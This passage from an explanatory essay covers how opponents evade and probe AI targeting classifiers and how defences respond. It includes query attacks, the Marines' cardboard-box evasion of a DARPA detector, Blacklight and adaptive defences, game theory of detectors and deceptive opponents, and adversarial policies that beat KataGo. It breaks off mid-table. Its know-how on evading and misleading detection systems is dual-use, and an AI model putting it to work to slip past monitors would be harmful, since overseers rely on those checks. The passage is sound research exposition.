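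Twenty queries would gain an army very little, even if it could manage that many. Each search finds a change for one photograph in which the attacker controls every pixel. An army can alter only the truck, and the same paint has to work from different heights and angles, in changing light and against different backgrounds. Even for online attacks, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, call the number of queries "a major obstacle to practical deployment". Testing a classifier by sending trucks down a supply road is far slower and more expensive. An opponent that cannot carry out the search may still get a disguise another way, for example by computing one against a different model and hoping that it also works against the real one.

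### Testing a disguise on the road

An army that already has a promising disguise only needs to find out whether it works. Suppose a truck with a useless disguise survives 30% of its passes along a watched road and a truck with a good one survives 70%. A single survival is 70/30, or about 2.3, times as likely if the disguise is good. Five survivals in a row are (70/30)⁵, or about 69, times as likely, which is strong evidence that the disguise works.

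The army's confidence should also depend on how plausible the disguise was before the test. If only one disguise in ten works, the odds start at 9 to 1 against, and five survivals turn them into nearly 8 to 1 in favour. A loss cancels one survival, so four survivals and one loss favour the disguise by about 13 to 1 before the starting odds are taken into account. An army that dropped every disguise at its first loss would get rid of useless ones after 1.4 passes on average, but it would also discard the 83% of good ones that lose a truck within five passes.

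The calculation attributes every survival to the disguise, which is often wrong. Suppose that on half of all passes no strike would have come whatever the disguise, because no drone was overhead or no weapon was free. A useless disguise then survives 65% of passes and a good one 85%, so five survivals in a row favour the good one by less than 4 to 1. The army would need 16 in a row to reach the earlier 69 to 1.

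A single cause that protects the trucks on all five passes weakens the evidence more. If the trucks all drove on the same night, and there was a 10% chance that fog had grounded every drone, then a useless disguise had a 10.2% chance of surviving all five passes and a good one had a 25.1% chance. The odds fall to about 2.5 to 1, from 69 to 1. Passes on other nights would help, but more passes on that night would not, because fog would explain 20 survivals as well as it explains five.

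Selective reports can make a useless disguise look effective even without fog. The chance that a useless disguise survives five passes is about one in 400. If crews along a front improvise 400 useless disguises, one will probably survive five passes by luck, and other units are more likely to hear about that crew than about the rest. An army can correct for this if it counts every attempt, but not if it relies on stories from returning drivers.

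The operator may also recognise the disguise but deliberately let the first few trucks through, hoping that the opponent will repaint the whole fleet in a pattern the classifier can easily find. If there is even a 5% chance that the operator would do this when a disguise is useless, five survivals leave the odds that the disguise works at only about 3 to 1. Because the spared trucks deliver their loads, holding fire makes sense only if the opponent is likely to act on the false result.

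### The Marines and the cardboard box

Some opponents need hardly any probes because they can guess what the classifier has learned. In the best-known example, Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, tells the story in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) and heard it from Phil Root, deputy director of the US military's research agency DARPA. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* traces the detector to Squad X, a DARPA programme meant to make small infantry units more aware of their surroundings.

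The engineers spent six days training the detector with a squad of Marines. On the seventh day, they tested it with a game the Marines had devised, according to Business Insider. Eight Marines placed the robot carrying the detector in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to get close enough to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of him. None of the eight was detected, Root told Scharre. Task & Purpose explains that the detector could identify a person walking and little else. PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) reports that the Marines worked out how to beat it within a day.

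Eight successes out of eight show that the detector was weak against these methods, but not how weak. Two pairs of Marines moved together, so there were at most six separate attempts. Six successes in a row would happen 5% of the time if the detector caught 39% of such approaches. The evidence is also one man's recollection, and the press accounts all repeat the same book.

The Marines had unusual advantages. They had served as the detector's training examples for six days, so they knew that it had mostly seen people walking upright. They faced one sensor and no human guard. A guard would surely have noticed a cardboard box crossing a traffic circle, and Root recalled that "you could hear them giggling the whole time." The Marines also ran no risk of being shot if they failed.

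The story shows that query counts can overstate how hard a classifier is to evade. A search algorithm starts with no idea of what the classifier has learned, while a soldier can start from the obvious guess that software trained on walking people may not recognise someone rolling. The story doesn't show that the training backfired, because nobody ran the same game against the detector as it was before the six days.

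### Defences that recognise a search

A search by queries can be detected because each test image differs only slightly from the last. Stateful defences keep a record of earlier queries and look for this similarity. Early versions kept a separate record for each user account, so an attacker could evade them by opening more accounts. Blacklight, published in 2022, compares all incoming images, whoever sends them. It reduces each image to a set of short fingerprints and raises an alarm when too many of them match those of recent images.

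Liu and colleagues tested Blacklight against six older attacks. It detected five of them every time and the sixth 95% of the time. Detection took an average of two to 11 queries, depending on the attack. Blacklight also caught their own attack in more than three-quarters of cases. They then added random noise to each query so that the fingerprints no longer matched. Blacklight detected none of the noisy attacks, which succeeded on about 40% of images within 100 queries.

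Rejecting a suspicious query also shows the attacker that it was detected. An attack called OARS uses these rejections to adjust its queries until they pass. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes a defence that misleads the attacker instead. If a new image is similar enough to the last one the defence identified as part of an attack, it returns the second most likely label as if nothing were wrong. Loosening the similarity limit catches more of the attack's queries but also gives more innocent users wrong answers.

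Tsingenopoulos and colleagues let both sides learn by trial and error. The adaptive defence learned how to set the similarity limit for each query. The adaptive attack learned how large its steps should be and, against the stronger defences, when to rotate or otherwise transform an image so it no longer resembled the previous one. Half of the queries came from the attacker and half from innocent users. The researchers tried two published attacks. Guessing Smart makes random changes and keeps the improvements, while HopSkipJump uses batches of queries to estimate the best direction. Each attack had 5,000 queries to force a chosen label on a CIFAR-10 image, and they repeated the test on 100 pairs of images.

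| Attack | Defence | Guessing Smart succeeded | HopSkipJump succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | none | 5% | 100% |
| adaptive | none | 100% | 100% |
| standard | fixed | 0% | 7% |
| adaptive | fixed | 93% | 85% |
| standard | adaptive | 0% | 0% |
| adaptive | adaptive, then frozen | 30% | 2% |
| both still learning, best result for the attacker | | 5% | 23% |
| both still learning, best result for the defender | | 0% | 1% |

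A fixed defence decayed under an adaptive attack but kept some of its benefit, holding the attacks to success rates of 93% and 85%, compared with 100% when there was no defence. A defence that kept learning did much better. In all the experiments where both sides kept learning, including those on handwritten digits, the attacker's best success rates ranged from 1% to 36%. Success rates levelled off after several rounds of adaptation and did not return to their starting level. While the defence misled the attacker, accuracy on innocent users' images stayed within half a percentage point of its original 91.7%.

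Hardening the classifier by adversarial training helped much less. It lowered accuracy on innocent images to 87.8%, and HopSkipJump still succeeded every time when there was no other defence. (Yuan and colleagues found hardening far more effective, but they allowed smaller changes to the image.) Hardening may even have done harm when combined with Blacklight, which OARS beat in 50% of tests on the ordinary classifier and 72% on the hardened one. That is a single comparison on small images, but it suggests engineers should test defences together as well as separately.

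The study tests one attacker at a time on two sets of small, simple images. Its defence also had a steady supply of attacks to learn from, which few operators will have before a war starts.

### Which defences work on a battlefield

An opponent probing the classifier on a supply road can make only a limited number of queries, a limit that websites have to impose by rule. If the opponent captures a working copy of the classifier, that limit no longer applies. It can then run thousands of queries in a laboratory, and defences that depend on noticing those queries will not help.

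Detecting an opponent's probing by looking for similar images is harder on a road than on a website. A drone camera that follows one truck produces hundreds of nearly identical frames, and an ordinary convoy consists of nearly identical trucks, so an alarm like Blacklight's would go off constantly. The operator would have to look for a more specific pattern, such as vehicles that differ in one detail and travel the same stretch of road without delivering anything. Someone would also have to collect and compare the footage, which a reusable surveillance drone can send back but a weapon that flies into its target under heavy jamming may not.

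An operator can give false answers in war, but it gives up much more by doing so than a website, which loses nothing by returning a wrong label. On a road the opponent sees only strikes and safe arrivals, so to mislead the opponent, the operator must spare a truck it could have hit or use a munition on something it knows to be a dummy. A truck on a trial run may also be carrying ammunition, whereas a probe of a website gives the attacker only information. The operator therefore can't mislead the opponent thousands of times, as Tsingenopoulos and colleagues did, but it might do so a few times, when the opponent appears to be deciding whether to adopt a disguise.

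The operator gives up less by making the classifier's true answers harder for the enemy to interpret. If it waits an hour before striking a flagged truck, or strikes the truck at a depot along with other vehicles, the crew's commanders have more trouble working out what gave the truck away. However, the truck may unload or disappear during the delay.

Continual learning protected the classifier best in the experiments, but it conflicts with standard practice for safety-critical software. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues note that the best practice is to freeze a model once engineers have validated it, so that retraining introduces no new faults. In their design, the classifier stays frozen and only the part that decides how to answer keeps learning. A military operator could do the same by leaving the validated classifier alone and varying when and how forces act on what it flags.

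### Chinese writing on testing enemy algorithms

Chinese military writers treat an opponent's software as something to study and attack. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, published in November 2025, surveys their work on what they call "counter-AI warfare". Some of these analysts urge planners to defeat enemy algorithms by testing how they make decisions and by manoeuvring in unexpected ways to upset the patterns they favour. The newspaper *PLA Daily* describes attacking the enemy's data, algorithms and computing power at once. Attacks on data include coatings and emitters that give a vehicle the radar, heat or visual signature of another type.

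Defense One paraphrases these writings without explaining how the testing would work or how many trials it would take. The most concrete case is a night exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Red force set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of troops. The Blue force's sensors and AI-assisted targeting identified these as real, and Blue opened fire. This revealed Blue's firing positions, and Red destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units.

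The Chinese military both ran and judged the exercise, so the losses are weak evidence of what would happen in a war. Still, the method illustrates a danger to the operator that the query experiments leave out. A website risks nothing by answering a query, but a battery that fires at a decoy reveals its position. The enemy can use that information even if it learns nothing about how the classifier works.

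In April 2025, *PLA Daily* also warned that China's own commanders can become dependent on the technology and amplify biases in its training data. The newspaper recommended adding deception to simulations and war games so that officers practise recognising and overruling bad advice from the software.

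## A game between a detector and an evader

An operator's gain from refining a classifier depends on how the opponent responds, which in turn depends on the classifier. Game theory addresses this by working out what each side would do if it knew how the other was choosing. In this analysis, the opponent's response can eliminate the benefit of a refinement, but the operator ends up worse off only if something else also goes wrong.

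### Taking turns

Much of the early theory came from work on spam filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes a game between a classifier and an adversary who disguises malicious objects as innocent ones. It lists camouflage against aerial surveillance among its examples of such arms races.

The classifier's owner spends resources to measure each feature and loses something whenever a label is wrong. The adversary gains when a malicious object passes as innocent and, as in Lowd and Meek's later work, looks for the disguise that works with the fewest resources. If even that disguise would take more than it is worth to him, he leaves the object as it is.

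The classifier adds up the evidence from each feature. Suppose a truck's score is 3 points over the threshold, and the opponent can make three changes. The first removes 2 points and takes 1 unit of effort, the second removes 1.5 points and takes 2 units, and the third removes 3 points and takes 6 units. The easiest sufficient disguise combines the first two changes and takes 3 units. If getting the truck past the classifier is worth 5 units of effort to the opponent, it disguises the truck.

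Suppose the operator refines the classifier so that the truck scores 5 points over the threshold. The opponent now needs the first and third changes to evade it. Together they cost 7, which is more than the opponent would gain, so it sends the truck undisguised and the classifier flags it. A smaller refinement, to 3.4 points over the threshold, would have achieved nothing, because the original disguise removes 3.5 points. In this model, refining the classifier helps the operator when the least costly disguise that still works costs more than the opponent gains from it.

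Dalvi and colleagues had the two sides move in turn. The classifier starts out as if nobody were interfering, the adversary finds his best disguise, and the classifier is then adjusted to counter that disguise. In their spam experiments, a classifier adjusted in this way greatly outperformed an ordinary one. However, the adversary in the model knows the classifier completely, which Lowd and Meek called unrealistic. He also assumes that the classifier has not been adjusted to counter him.

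Dalvi and colleagues mostly studied a single move by each side. They left open what happens if both keep adjusting until they reach an equilibrium. That equilibrium is hard to compute because there are so many possible classifiers. Even five yes-or-no features allow more than four billion.

### Why the operator should be unpredictable

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, found the equilibrium for a simpler set of payoffs. Their defender observes someone who is an attacker with probability p and otherwise an ordinary user. The attacker chooses a behaviour v and receives R(v) if he escapes notice, or R(v) − c_d if the defender flags him. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus a penalty for each ordinary user it flags.

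A fixed threshold works badly for this defender. If the defender flags every behaviour worth 50 or more to an attacker, the attacker chooses one worth 49. If the defender then lowers the threshold to 49, the attacker moves to 48. Each reduction also flags more ordinary users, until the defender would do better to raise the threshold again. Dritsoula and colleagues showed that in equilibrium the defender usually picks its threshold at random from a range.

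The probabilities follow from making the attacker indifferent between the behaviours in that range. If he moves from a reward of rᵢ₋₁ to the next higher reward rᵢ, he gains the difference but can now also be caught by the threshold at rᵢ. If the defender uses that threshold with probability βᵢ, his expected loss rises by c_d × βᵢ. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

βᵢ = (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) / c_d.

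In the numerical example, rewards rise in steps of 1 and the attacker loses 120 if detected, so the defender uses each threshold inside the range with probability 1/120. The attacker also randomises by copying the behaviour of ordinary users, but only the kinds that bring him the highest rewards.

Dritsoula and colleagues also used the model to ask whether a defender should buy a new sensor. In their example, the defender watches how often someone visits a valuable server, and the new sensor reveals how many of that person's other connections fail. The defender gained while the attacker did not know about the sensor, and lost part of that gain once the attacker found out. When both sides had fully adjusted, the attacker's response had "greatly diminished" the benefit, but the defender was still better off than without the sensor.

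The attacker in this model keeps his reward even if the defender detects him. This assumption fits a truck struck on its way home after delivering its load, but not one struck on its way to the front. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with spam, since a blocked message earns the spammer nothing.

### A game with two detectors

A smaller game with invented numbers shows how much an operator can gain by being unpredictable. The operator has two detectors, A and B, and can run only one each time a drone passes over a road. A flags 90% of undisguised trucks and B flags 60%. The opponent can disguise each truck against A or against B, but not both. Each detector flags 20% of the trucks disguised against it, and a disguise against one has no effect on the other.

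| Hit rate | Truck disguised against A | Truck disguised against B |
|---|---|---|
| Operator runs A | 20% | 90% |
| Operator runs B | 60% | 20% |

If the operator always runs A and the opponent knows it, the opponent disguises every truck against A and the hit rate is 20%. Even if A flagged every undisguised truck in laboratory tests, the hit rate would still be 20%. Always running B gives the same result.

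Suppose the operator instead chooses secretly before each pass, running A with probability q. The hit rate is then:

- for trucks disguised against A: 0.2q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.4q
- for trucks disguised against B: 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7q

The opponent will use whichever disguise gives the lower hit rate. Running A more often lowers the first rate and raises the second, so the operator does best where the two are equal. They are equal when q is 4/11 (about 36%), and the hit rate is then 45.5% whichever disguise the opponent chooses. The opponent can keep it from going higher by disguising 7/11 of its trucks (about 64%) against A.

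The operator runs its better detector on little more than a third of passes, because the opponent has more reason to disguise against it. The opponent's response also affects which refinements are worth making. The table compares four refinements of nine percentage points each, after both sides have adjusted.

| Refinement | Share of passes on which the operator runs A | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 45.5% |
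| A flags 99% of undisguised trucks instead of 90% | 34% | 46.6% |
| B flags 69% of undisguised trucks instead of 60% | 41% | 48.8% |
| A flags 29% of trucks disguised against it instead of 20% | 40% | 47.7% |
| B flags 29% of trucks disguised against it instead of 20% | 31% | 47.7% |

Improving the weaker detector, B, on undisguised trucks helps about three times as much as improving A, because the improvement matters more often. Before any refinement, A meets a truck disguised against B on 4/11 × 4/11 of passes, or 13%, while B meets a truck disguised against A on 7/11 × 7/11, or 40%. A laboratory that tested only undisguised trucks would rate the two improvements as equal and miss the last two refinements in the table.

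The benefit of mixing depends on how different the detectors are. If one disguise fools both, the hit rate is 20% whatever the operator does. If the disguise against A also lowers B's hit rate from 60% to 40%, the best mix finds 35.6% of trucks. An operator that can run both detectors at once and act on a flag from either would find at least 60%, more than any mix, but would also have to accept the false alarms of both.

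Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick (2020), at the US Naval Research Laboratory, tested a related idea in *Playing to Learn Better*. They kept several classifiers, each hardened against attacks of a different strength, and chose among them by repeatedly playing a game against a simulated adversary. On text data, this reduced the resources used for classification without lowering accuracy. Their main aim was to avoid using a resource-intensive classifier when a less demanding one would do, and they did not test the method on images or targets.

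### When a refinement can backfire

None of the refinements in the table lowered the hit rate, and in a zero-sum game none could. A game is zero-sum if one side loses exactly what the other gains. Let Mᵢⱼ be the hit rate when the operator runs detector i on a truck with disguise j, and let xᵢ be the probability that it runs detector i. The value of the game is the highest hit rate that the operator can guarantee:

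v(M) = max over x of [ min over j of Σᵢ xᵢMᵢⱼ ].

Suppose a refinement raises one or more of the Mᵢⱼ and lowers none. If the operator keeps its old mix, its hit rate against each disguise rises or stays the same. The lowest of those rates therefore cannot fall, and the operator will change its mix only if that raises the lowest rate. Adding a new detector cannot lower the value either, because the operator is free not to use it.

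Dritsoula and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for their game. The defender's equilibrium strategy maximises the minimum payoff it can receive, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker behaves irrationally.

For a refinement to backfire, then, the situation must differ from this game in some way. It can do so in at least four ways:

- The refinement raises one entry in the table but lowers another. Suppose retraining raises A's hit rate on undisguised trucks from 90% to 99% by making it rely more on a single feature, and its hit rate on trucks disguised against it falls from 20% to 10%. The best mix now finds 44.5% of trucks, a point less than before, although A's laboratory score has risen by nine.
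- The refinement takes money or attention from other checks. If the engineers who improve A stop maintaining B, and B's hit rate on undisguised trucks drops from 60% to 50%, the best mix finds only 41.7%. The airport that cut its random searches to make room for a profile had the same problem.
- The operator becomes predictable. If A's new score of 99% persuades the operator to run it on every pass, the hit rate falls from 45.5% to 20%. Running A on just half of the passes would lower it to 40%.
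- The refinement harms people outside the game, such as civilians whom the classifier wrongly flags. Their losses do not appear anywhere in a table of hit rates.

Evading the detector can also hurt the opponent without giving the operator any hits, so the game is not zero-sum. Suppose a detector flags 60% of trucks by day and 30% at night, and the delays of driving at night hurt the opponent as much as losing another 35% of its trucks. The opponent drives by day, because driving at night would be equivalent to losing 65%. If the operator raises the daytime hit rate to 80%, the opponent switches to driving at night. The hit rate falls from 60% to 30%, but the opponent's total burden rises from 60 to 65. The refinement backfires if the operator wants to destroy trucks, but helps if it wants to disrupt supplies.

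### Retraining as a loop

In equilibrium, both sides have finished adjusting, but a real operator keeps retraining its classifier on recent data. The opponent reacts to each new version, and the results of that reaction become the next training data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this loop stabilizes. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the thing it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

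Let θ stand for the numbers that define a classifier, D(θ) for the data that appear once the operator uses that classifier, and ℓ(z; θ) for the classifier's loss, or penalty for error, on an example z. Each round of retraining finds the classifier with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous one produced. A classifier is a stable point if retraining on the data it produces gives the same classifier back. In symbols, θ* is stable if

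θ* = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*).

Whether retraining reaches such a point depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the classifier. Perdomo and colleagues measure the shift by the average distance that probability has to move to turn one set of data into the other.
- Strong convexity, γ, describes how sharply the loss curves upwards on either side of the best classifier. The larger γ is, the less a given change in the data moves the best classifier.
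- Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the classifier or the data change.

Retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, where ε is the sensitivity of the data to the classifier, γ is the strong convexity and β is the smoothness. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of about a thousand. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never converge.

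Perdomo and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 18,357 real credit records, in which loan applicants could alter three of their ten features to look more creditworthy. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly to the classifier but diverged when they responded strongly.

They also give a simple example in which retraining alternates endlessly between two predictions. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The true outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. If the model predicts 1, every outcome is 0, so retraining makes it predict 0. Every outcome is then 1, so retraining switches it back. Each version fits the previous data perfectly but is as wrong as possible about the next. Always predicting one half would cut the squared error to a quarter, but retraining never produces that prediction.

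An operator could fall into the same cycle with the two detectors. Suppose that each month it switches to whichever detector would have done better on last month's trucks, so it alternates between A and B as the opponent disguises the trucks against each in turn. If the opponent changes its disguise immediately after each switch, the hit rate stays at 20%, compared with 45.5% for the random mix. But if the change takes half of each month, the hit rate is 90% or 60%, depending on the detector, for the first half and 20% for the second. That averages 47.5%, slightly more than the mix. Regular retraining can therefore find more trucks than random mixing when the opponent adapts slowly enough.

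A stable classifier can still perform badly. If A were the only detector in the two-detector game, always running it would be stable because nothing could replace it, but it would still miss four trucks in five. Perdomo and colleagues showed that a stable classifier is close to the best possible one when the data respond weakly to the classifier and the loss meets certain conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable classifier is the worst one available once its effect on the data is counted.

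Data also change for reasons unrelated to the classifier, such as the arrival of winter or a new type of truck. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) adds such outside changes to the model. When only part of the data responds to the classifier, retraining converges under a weaker condition. However, large outside changes can move the stable point far between rounds, so the operator may have to keep retraining to reach it.

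### An opponent who controls the lesson

So far the opponent has only reacted to each new classifier. It could also act so that the operator learns the wrong thing. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies this in security games, where a defender divides its guards among several targets and an attacker watches the pattern before choosing which to attack. If the defender does not know which targets the attacker values most, it can try different patterns and observe how the attacker responds.

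In their example, one guard protects two targets, which we can call a depot and a bridge. A successful attack on either costs the defender 1. The attacker gains 3 from the depot and 1 from the bridge. If the defender learns these gains, it guards the depot three-quarters of the time and the bridge one-quarter. The attacker then expects to gain 0.75 from either target. By the usual convention, he breaks the tie in the defender's favour and attacks the depot, so the defender's expected loss is 0.25.

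Now suppose that during the learning period the attacker behaves as if the depot were worth only 1 to him. The defender concludes that the attacker values both targets equally, and so guards each half the time. The attacker then strikes the depot, where he now expects to gain 1.5, and the defender's expected loss doubles to 0.5.

Gan and colleagues proved that an attacker in these games can always get its best possible result by leading the defender to play its maximin strategy, the one that gives the defender the best worst-case result. In the example, that means guarding each target half the time. The defender could have worked out this strategy without knowing anything about the attacker, so learning leaves it no better or worse off than if it had never tried. In the terms used earlier, the gain from learning decays completely, and the effort is a net loss if it used any resources.

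A later paper, *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), shows that this result does not hold for every game in which one side commits first and the other responds. But the problem is wider than one type of game. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, also later work, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) showed that, under several assumptions about how the learning works, the responding side can always compute false preferences that are at least nearly optimal for deceiving the side that commits first.

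As a remedy, Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to a policy for using whatever it learns. In the example, when an attacker seems to value both targets equally, the defender could guard the bridge 49% of the time instead of 50%. An attacker who really valued them equally would now attack the bridge, so the deceiver has to do the same to keep up the pretence. He gains about 0.5, less than the 0.75 he could have gained by behaving honestly.

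The loss a defender suffers by ignoring possible deception varies widely. In games that Gan and colleagues generated at random, the loss was usually small, but it became large when the attacker could imitate someone whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) constructs an example in which the loss is very large.

An opponent could use the same kind of deception against a classifier that the operator retrains on images from the battlefield. Suppose a classifier flags 60% of an army's trucks. The army puts a conspicuous marking on all of them, and the operator retrains the classifier on the new images. The retrained classifier relies on the marking and flags 95% of the marked trucks. When the army removes the marking, the classifier flags only 40% of the trucks, compared with the 60% it would have flagged without retraining.

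This is a true backfire, but the army loses many trucks in setting up the deception. While the trucks carry the marking, the retrained classifier flags an extra 35% of them. If the army loses a truck for every flag, then to break even it must send at least 1.75 times as many trucks after removing the marking as it sent with the marking while the retrained classifier was in use. The operator can limit the damage by keeping the old classifier and returning to it when the hit rate drops. Retraining then adds an option instead of replacing one, and adding an option cannot lower the value of a zero-sum game to the operator.

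### Assumptions that fail in war

Both sides in the two-detector game know every hit rate in the table. In war, the opponent has to estimate them from a few ambiguous encounters, and the operator cannot measure how well its detectors work against disguises it has not seen. But the operator's estimates do not have to be exact. In the game, any secret mix of the two detectors guarantees a hit rate of more than 20%, and running A on anywhere from a fifth to four-fifths of passes guarantees at least 28%.

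The mix also has to remain secret. If the two detectors fly on drones that look different, a driver can tell which one is overhead. Knowing this doesn't help him much if the disguise is paint, because he can't repaint the truck before the drone arrives, but it would help if he could throw a cover over the truck in seconds.

Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given classifier produces the same data every time it is used. But an army that has already developed a disguise can bring it back much faster the next time, so an operator that returns to an old classifier may get a shorter period of high hit rates than before. Armies may also react in jumps, which the condition for convergence rules out. For example, a commander may not respond to a small improvement in a classifier until losses reach a certain level, and then order the whole fleet repainted.

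The theory of retraining also assumes that the operator collects a fair sample with correct labels. In practice, trucks that the classifier misses may never enter the training set. Suppose half of 100 trucks are disguised, and the classifier flags 90% of the undisguised ones and 20% of the disguised ones. It flags 45 undisguised trucks and 10 disguised ones. If the operator retrains only on flagged trucks, disguised trucks make up 18% of its examples instead of 50%. The more effective the disguise, the fewer disguised trucks the operator has to learn from.

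Finally, Gan and colleagues leave out what happens during the learning period and assume that the attacker keeps up his pretence afterwards. An army may lose many trucks while it pretends, which would make deception less attractive than it is in their model. But it can also drop the pretence when that suits it best, such as at the start of an offensive, when the operator may have no time to retrain the classifier.

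## Go programs hardened against attack and beaten again

The best record of attackers adapting to repeated improvements in a learned system comes from the board game Go. Researchers attacked a Go program, hardened it and attacked it again, measuring how much computing each side needed. The program's neural network does a job comparable to a targeting classifier's, judging from the pattern of stones which groups will survive and who will win.

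### A program stronger than any human

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of the other side's stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the program in these experiments, is free to download and learned by playing against itself. It uses a network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches through possible continuations. Each step of the search is called a visit, and KataGo plays better with more visits per move.

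An early version of KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Later versions are much stronger. When Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played KataGo in 2026, he received a two-stone handicap and a time advantage to make the match roughly even, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

### How a weak player beats KataGo

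Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It could run KataGo's network on any position, which helped it predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's internal values.

Wang and colleagues' first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. Training this attacker took only 20 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games after Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result.

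The researchers trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo. Training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. It used about a hundred times as much computing as the old attacker, but the patch explains only part of the difference, because the new attacker could also beat KataGo when KataGo searched deeply.

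The new method is called the cyclic attack, and it works as follows:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up into a ring.
2. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which has few empty points left around it.
3. KataGo doesn't make that capture. For most of the game, its network puts the chance of a KataGo win above 99%.
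4. The attacker occupies the last empty point next to the ring and captures all of it, which decides the game. KataGo's estimate often collapses only one move earlier.

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals, but it is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs. A program can therefore be far stronger than any human on average and still lose badly to an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. People had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

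A KataGo developer explained the weakness in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later experiments. Ring-shaped groups rarely appear when the program plays itself, so the network has few examples to learn from. Rings also differ in size, in the group they enclose and in the stones around them, and what the network learns about one kind doesn't carry over well to others.

Humans can copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacking program's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server in more than 90% of games, without help from a computer. He won even after giving it a nine-stone handicap. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way. The attacking program did much worse against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

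### Practice on hand-made positions

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from hand-written positions with a cyclic attack already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo was beating the original attacker in 94.1% of games even without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

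Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the hardened program, and the attacker started winning again with a slightly different ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked two later versions. The table shows the best cyclic attacker they trained against each version.

| KataGo version | Additional training for the attacker | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | Attacker's win rate with more search |
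|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, not hardened | 2,223 GPU-days, from scratch | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

If hardening had steadily made KataGo safer, the additional training would have risen from row to row or the win rates would have fallen, but after May 2023 the opposite happened. The drop from 1,098 to 293 GPU-days probably doesn't mean that KataGo became easier to attack, because the attacker trained for 293 GPU-days against the May 2024 version also beat the December version more often than the attacker trained against that version did. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the slower attacker's training schedule was too long and that it happened to settle on a narrow form of the attack. Both attackers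 started from the one that beat the May 2023 version, so an attacker starting from scratch would have needed thousands more GPU-days.

Hardening helped against attacks the developers had already seen. In February 2024 they added positions from the latest attacks to KataGo's practice games. By May, the attacker from the December row was winning 3% of games at 4,096 visits, down from 65%.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that involves no ring. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then can't capture back because the rules forbid recreating an earlier board position. The attack won 91% of games against the December version at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more. After the developers added positions from this attack too, the attack won none of 200 games.

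### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The developers had used few practice positions, and added them only after somebody had found an attack. Tseng and colleagues tested whether more intensive training could leave no attacks to find. They started with the unhardened 2022 version of KataGo and the original attacker. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then froze KataGo and trained the attacker until it won again or reached its computing limit. This method, called iterated adversarial training, repeats the kind of training that hardened the image classifiers.

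| Round | Training for KataGo (GPU-days) | Training for the attacker (GPU-days) | Most visits KataGo used while the attacker trained |
|---|---|---|---|
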